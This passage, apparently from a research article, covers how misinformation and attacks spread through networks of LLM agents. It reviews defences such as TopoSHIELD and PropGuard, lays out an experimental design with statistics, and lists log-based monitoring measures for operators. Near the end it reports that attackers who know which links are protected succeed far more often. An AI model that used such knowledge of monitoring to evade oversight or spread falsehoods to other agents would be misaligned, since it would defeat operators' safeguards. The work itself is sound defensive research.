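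Li and colleagues did measure the effect on ordinary tasks of a different defence, which checks whether messages agree with the reader's other evidence. Checking the 20% of links that their method ranked highest prevented 32.2% of attacks, with 93.3% accuracy on ordinary tasks. Checking the same share of links chosen at random prevented 14.0%, with 97.4% accuracy. Checking every link prevented 34.0% and lowered accuracy to 90.9%.

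In *TopoSHIELD* (Findings of ACL 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues use a graph neural network that follows interactions over time to score each agent's risk and how easily an attack could spread through each link. The system then cuts risky links and isolates compromised groups. They report that it reduced toxicity by 58% with GPT-4o while agents still completed more than 90% of their tasks. This result is for toxic content and may not carry over to factual errors.

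Victims can also have high risk scores, which makes them hard to distinguish from sources. In one example from *PropGuard* (2026), attackers scored 1.0 from the start, while honest agents began at 0 and reached as high as 0.93 two rounds later, after reading the attackers' messages. *PropGuard* breaks ties in favor of the earlier round, which helps it find the origin.

Neither *G-Safeguard* nor the abstract of *TopoSHIELD* reports a comparison with plain degree or centrality. Degree can't identify attackers that an experimenter places at random, but it may indicate which agents would do the most damage if compromised. A useful comparison would protect the same number of links with each method and measure how far the falsehood still spread.

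### A fair test of measures against labels

Suppose an experimenter compares four labels: random, small-world, scale-free and modular (tight groups with few links between them). Rings, stars and complete networks would be unsuitable because each has only one possible arrangement for a given number of agents. For each label, the experimenter generates 25 networks of 40 agents, five at each of five link counts from 80 to 160. Because every label has the same link counts, the number of links alone can't explain a difference between labels.

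In each network, a persistent source starts at three positions. The experimenter draws one at random from the third of agents with the most links, one from the middle third and one from the third with the fewest. Three models and ten false claims make 30 combinations, and each is run at every position:

$$4\times25\times3\times30=9{,}000\ \text{runs}.$$

Another 3,000 runs without a source show how many agents would have made the error anyway. Each agent gives an initial answer and then answers again in five further rounds, so the experiment needs about 2.9 million queries. Baumann and Starnini used about eight million to measure responses to four posts, so the experiment is feasible with small models.

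Testing several models matters because the riskiest network layout can differ between them. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which studied harmful tasks, Qwen3-VL's main risk score was 37% in a star and 20% to 21% in a chain or a mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh was riskiest, at 36%. GPT-5.4 did not score above 3% in any of the three layouts.

The experimenter then makes three forecasts of how many agents the source misleads:

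- The forecast from labels uses the average for networks with the same label, and a rough description of the source's position, such as "hub" or "edge".
- The forecast from measures uses density, degree heterogeneity, efficiency and clustering, along with the source's degree and closeness.
- The combined forecast uses all of this information.

The rough description of position keeps the comparison fair. Without it, the measures could win only because they reveal where the source was.

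The experimenter fits each forecast on 80 networks, applies it to the other 20, and repeats this until every network has had its turn. All runs on a network must stay together, or the forecast could succeed by remembering that network's average. If $y_g$ is the observed result for a held-out network and source position, $\hat y_g$ the forecast and $\bar y$ the average of the networks used for fitting, the score is

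$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_g(y_g-\hat y_g)^2}{\sum_g(y_g-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than predicting the average scores 0. If forecasts from labels scored 0.30, forecasts from measures 0.50 and forecasts from both 0.51, the measures would contain almost all the useful information in the labels, and more. If forecasts from both scored 0.65 instead, the labels would contain useful information that these measures lack. A harder test would hold out all 25 networks with one label, so that a forecast from labels would have no average for that label to use.

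None of this would work with the five networks in *NetSafe*, because a regression on four measures can fit any five results exactly.

### Why more runs can't replace more networks

Runs on the same network share whatever is peculiar to its arrangement, so they aren't independent evidence about its label. Suppose results vary between networks with the same label with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and between runs on one network with a standard deviation of 10. Each label has 25 networks and 2,250 runs, so the standard error of its average is

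$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{25}+\frac{10^2}{2250}}\approx0.83.$$

An analysis that treated all 2,250 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.23 instead. If two labels differed by one point, it would put the difference at 3.1 standard errors, which looks convincing. The correct figure is 0.9 standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

With one network per label, the standard error would be at least 4 points, no matter how many runs the experimenter added. In some experiments, the whole range between labels is smaller than that. In *MAS-Shield* (2025), for example, accuracy under attack ranged from 65.3% to 68.8% across a chain, a ring, a tree, a star and a complete network.

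Li and colleagues correctly treat each combination of model and network as one observation. Their study involved about 240,000 task executions, but the test of the message checker had only ten such combinations. The 95% intervals are therefore wide, from 21.0% to 44.2% for the 32.2% of attacks prevented and from 0.1% to 29.4% for random placement.

The same reasoning applies to models and claims. Thousands of runs with three models would still provide little evidence about a fourth.

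### What an operator can compute from message logs

Operators can calculate most of the following numbers without extra runs if their logs record each message's sender, reader, time and text.

| Number | How to compute it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in use | Divide the links with at least one read message by the permitted links | Whether the diagram resembles the working network | Whether agents rely on the messages |
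| Largest share of reading | Find the largest $s_{ij}$ for each reader | Which agents depend on a single contact | Whether that contact is reliable |
| Audience | Count each agent's readers, including those who read its posts on a board | Whose errors would reach the most agents directly | Whether the readers would believe them |
| Time-respecting reach | Start from one message and follow later messages forward | Which agents the claim could not have reached | Which of the others adopted it |
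| Switching rate | Record how often agents change their answer when $m$ of $k$ contacts disagree | A rough response function | Whether the contacts caused the change, or how agents would treat a new claim |
| Loss from masking | Repeat ordinary tasks with one link's messages replaced by filler | How much the group relies on that link | How persuasive a falsehood on it would be |

Unlike the others, masking needs new runs and tasks with known answers. An unlogged board would make any of these numbers misleading. The problem would be most serious for time-respecting reach, because an operator might wrongly clear an agent that had read the claim on that board.

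Operators can also track graph measures as the network changes. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution* proposes using Ollivier–Ricci curvature to find early signs of a cascade while individual messages still look harmless. This curvature tends to be low on links that bridge separate groups.

Operators should hide their ranking of risky links from potential attackers, and especially the list of links they protect. In a test on chains, rings and hub networks, Li and colleagues protected the two top-ranked links while an attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew only the ranking succeeded 9.2% of the time, but one who also knew which links were protected succeeded 58.3% of the time. Drawing the two protected links at random from the top four before each run reduced the better-informed attacker's success to 47.8% but raised the other attacker's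 to 12.8%.
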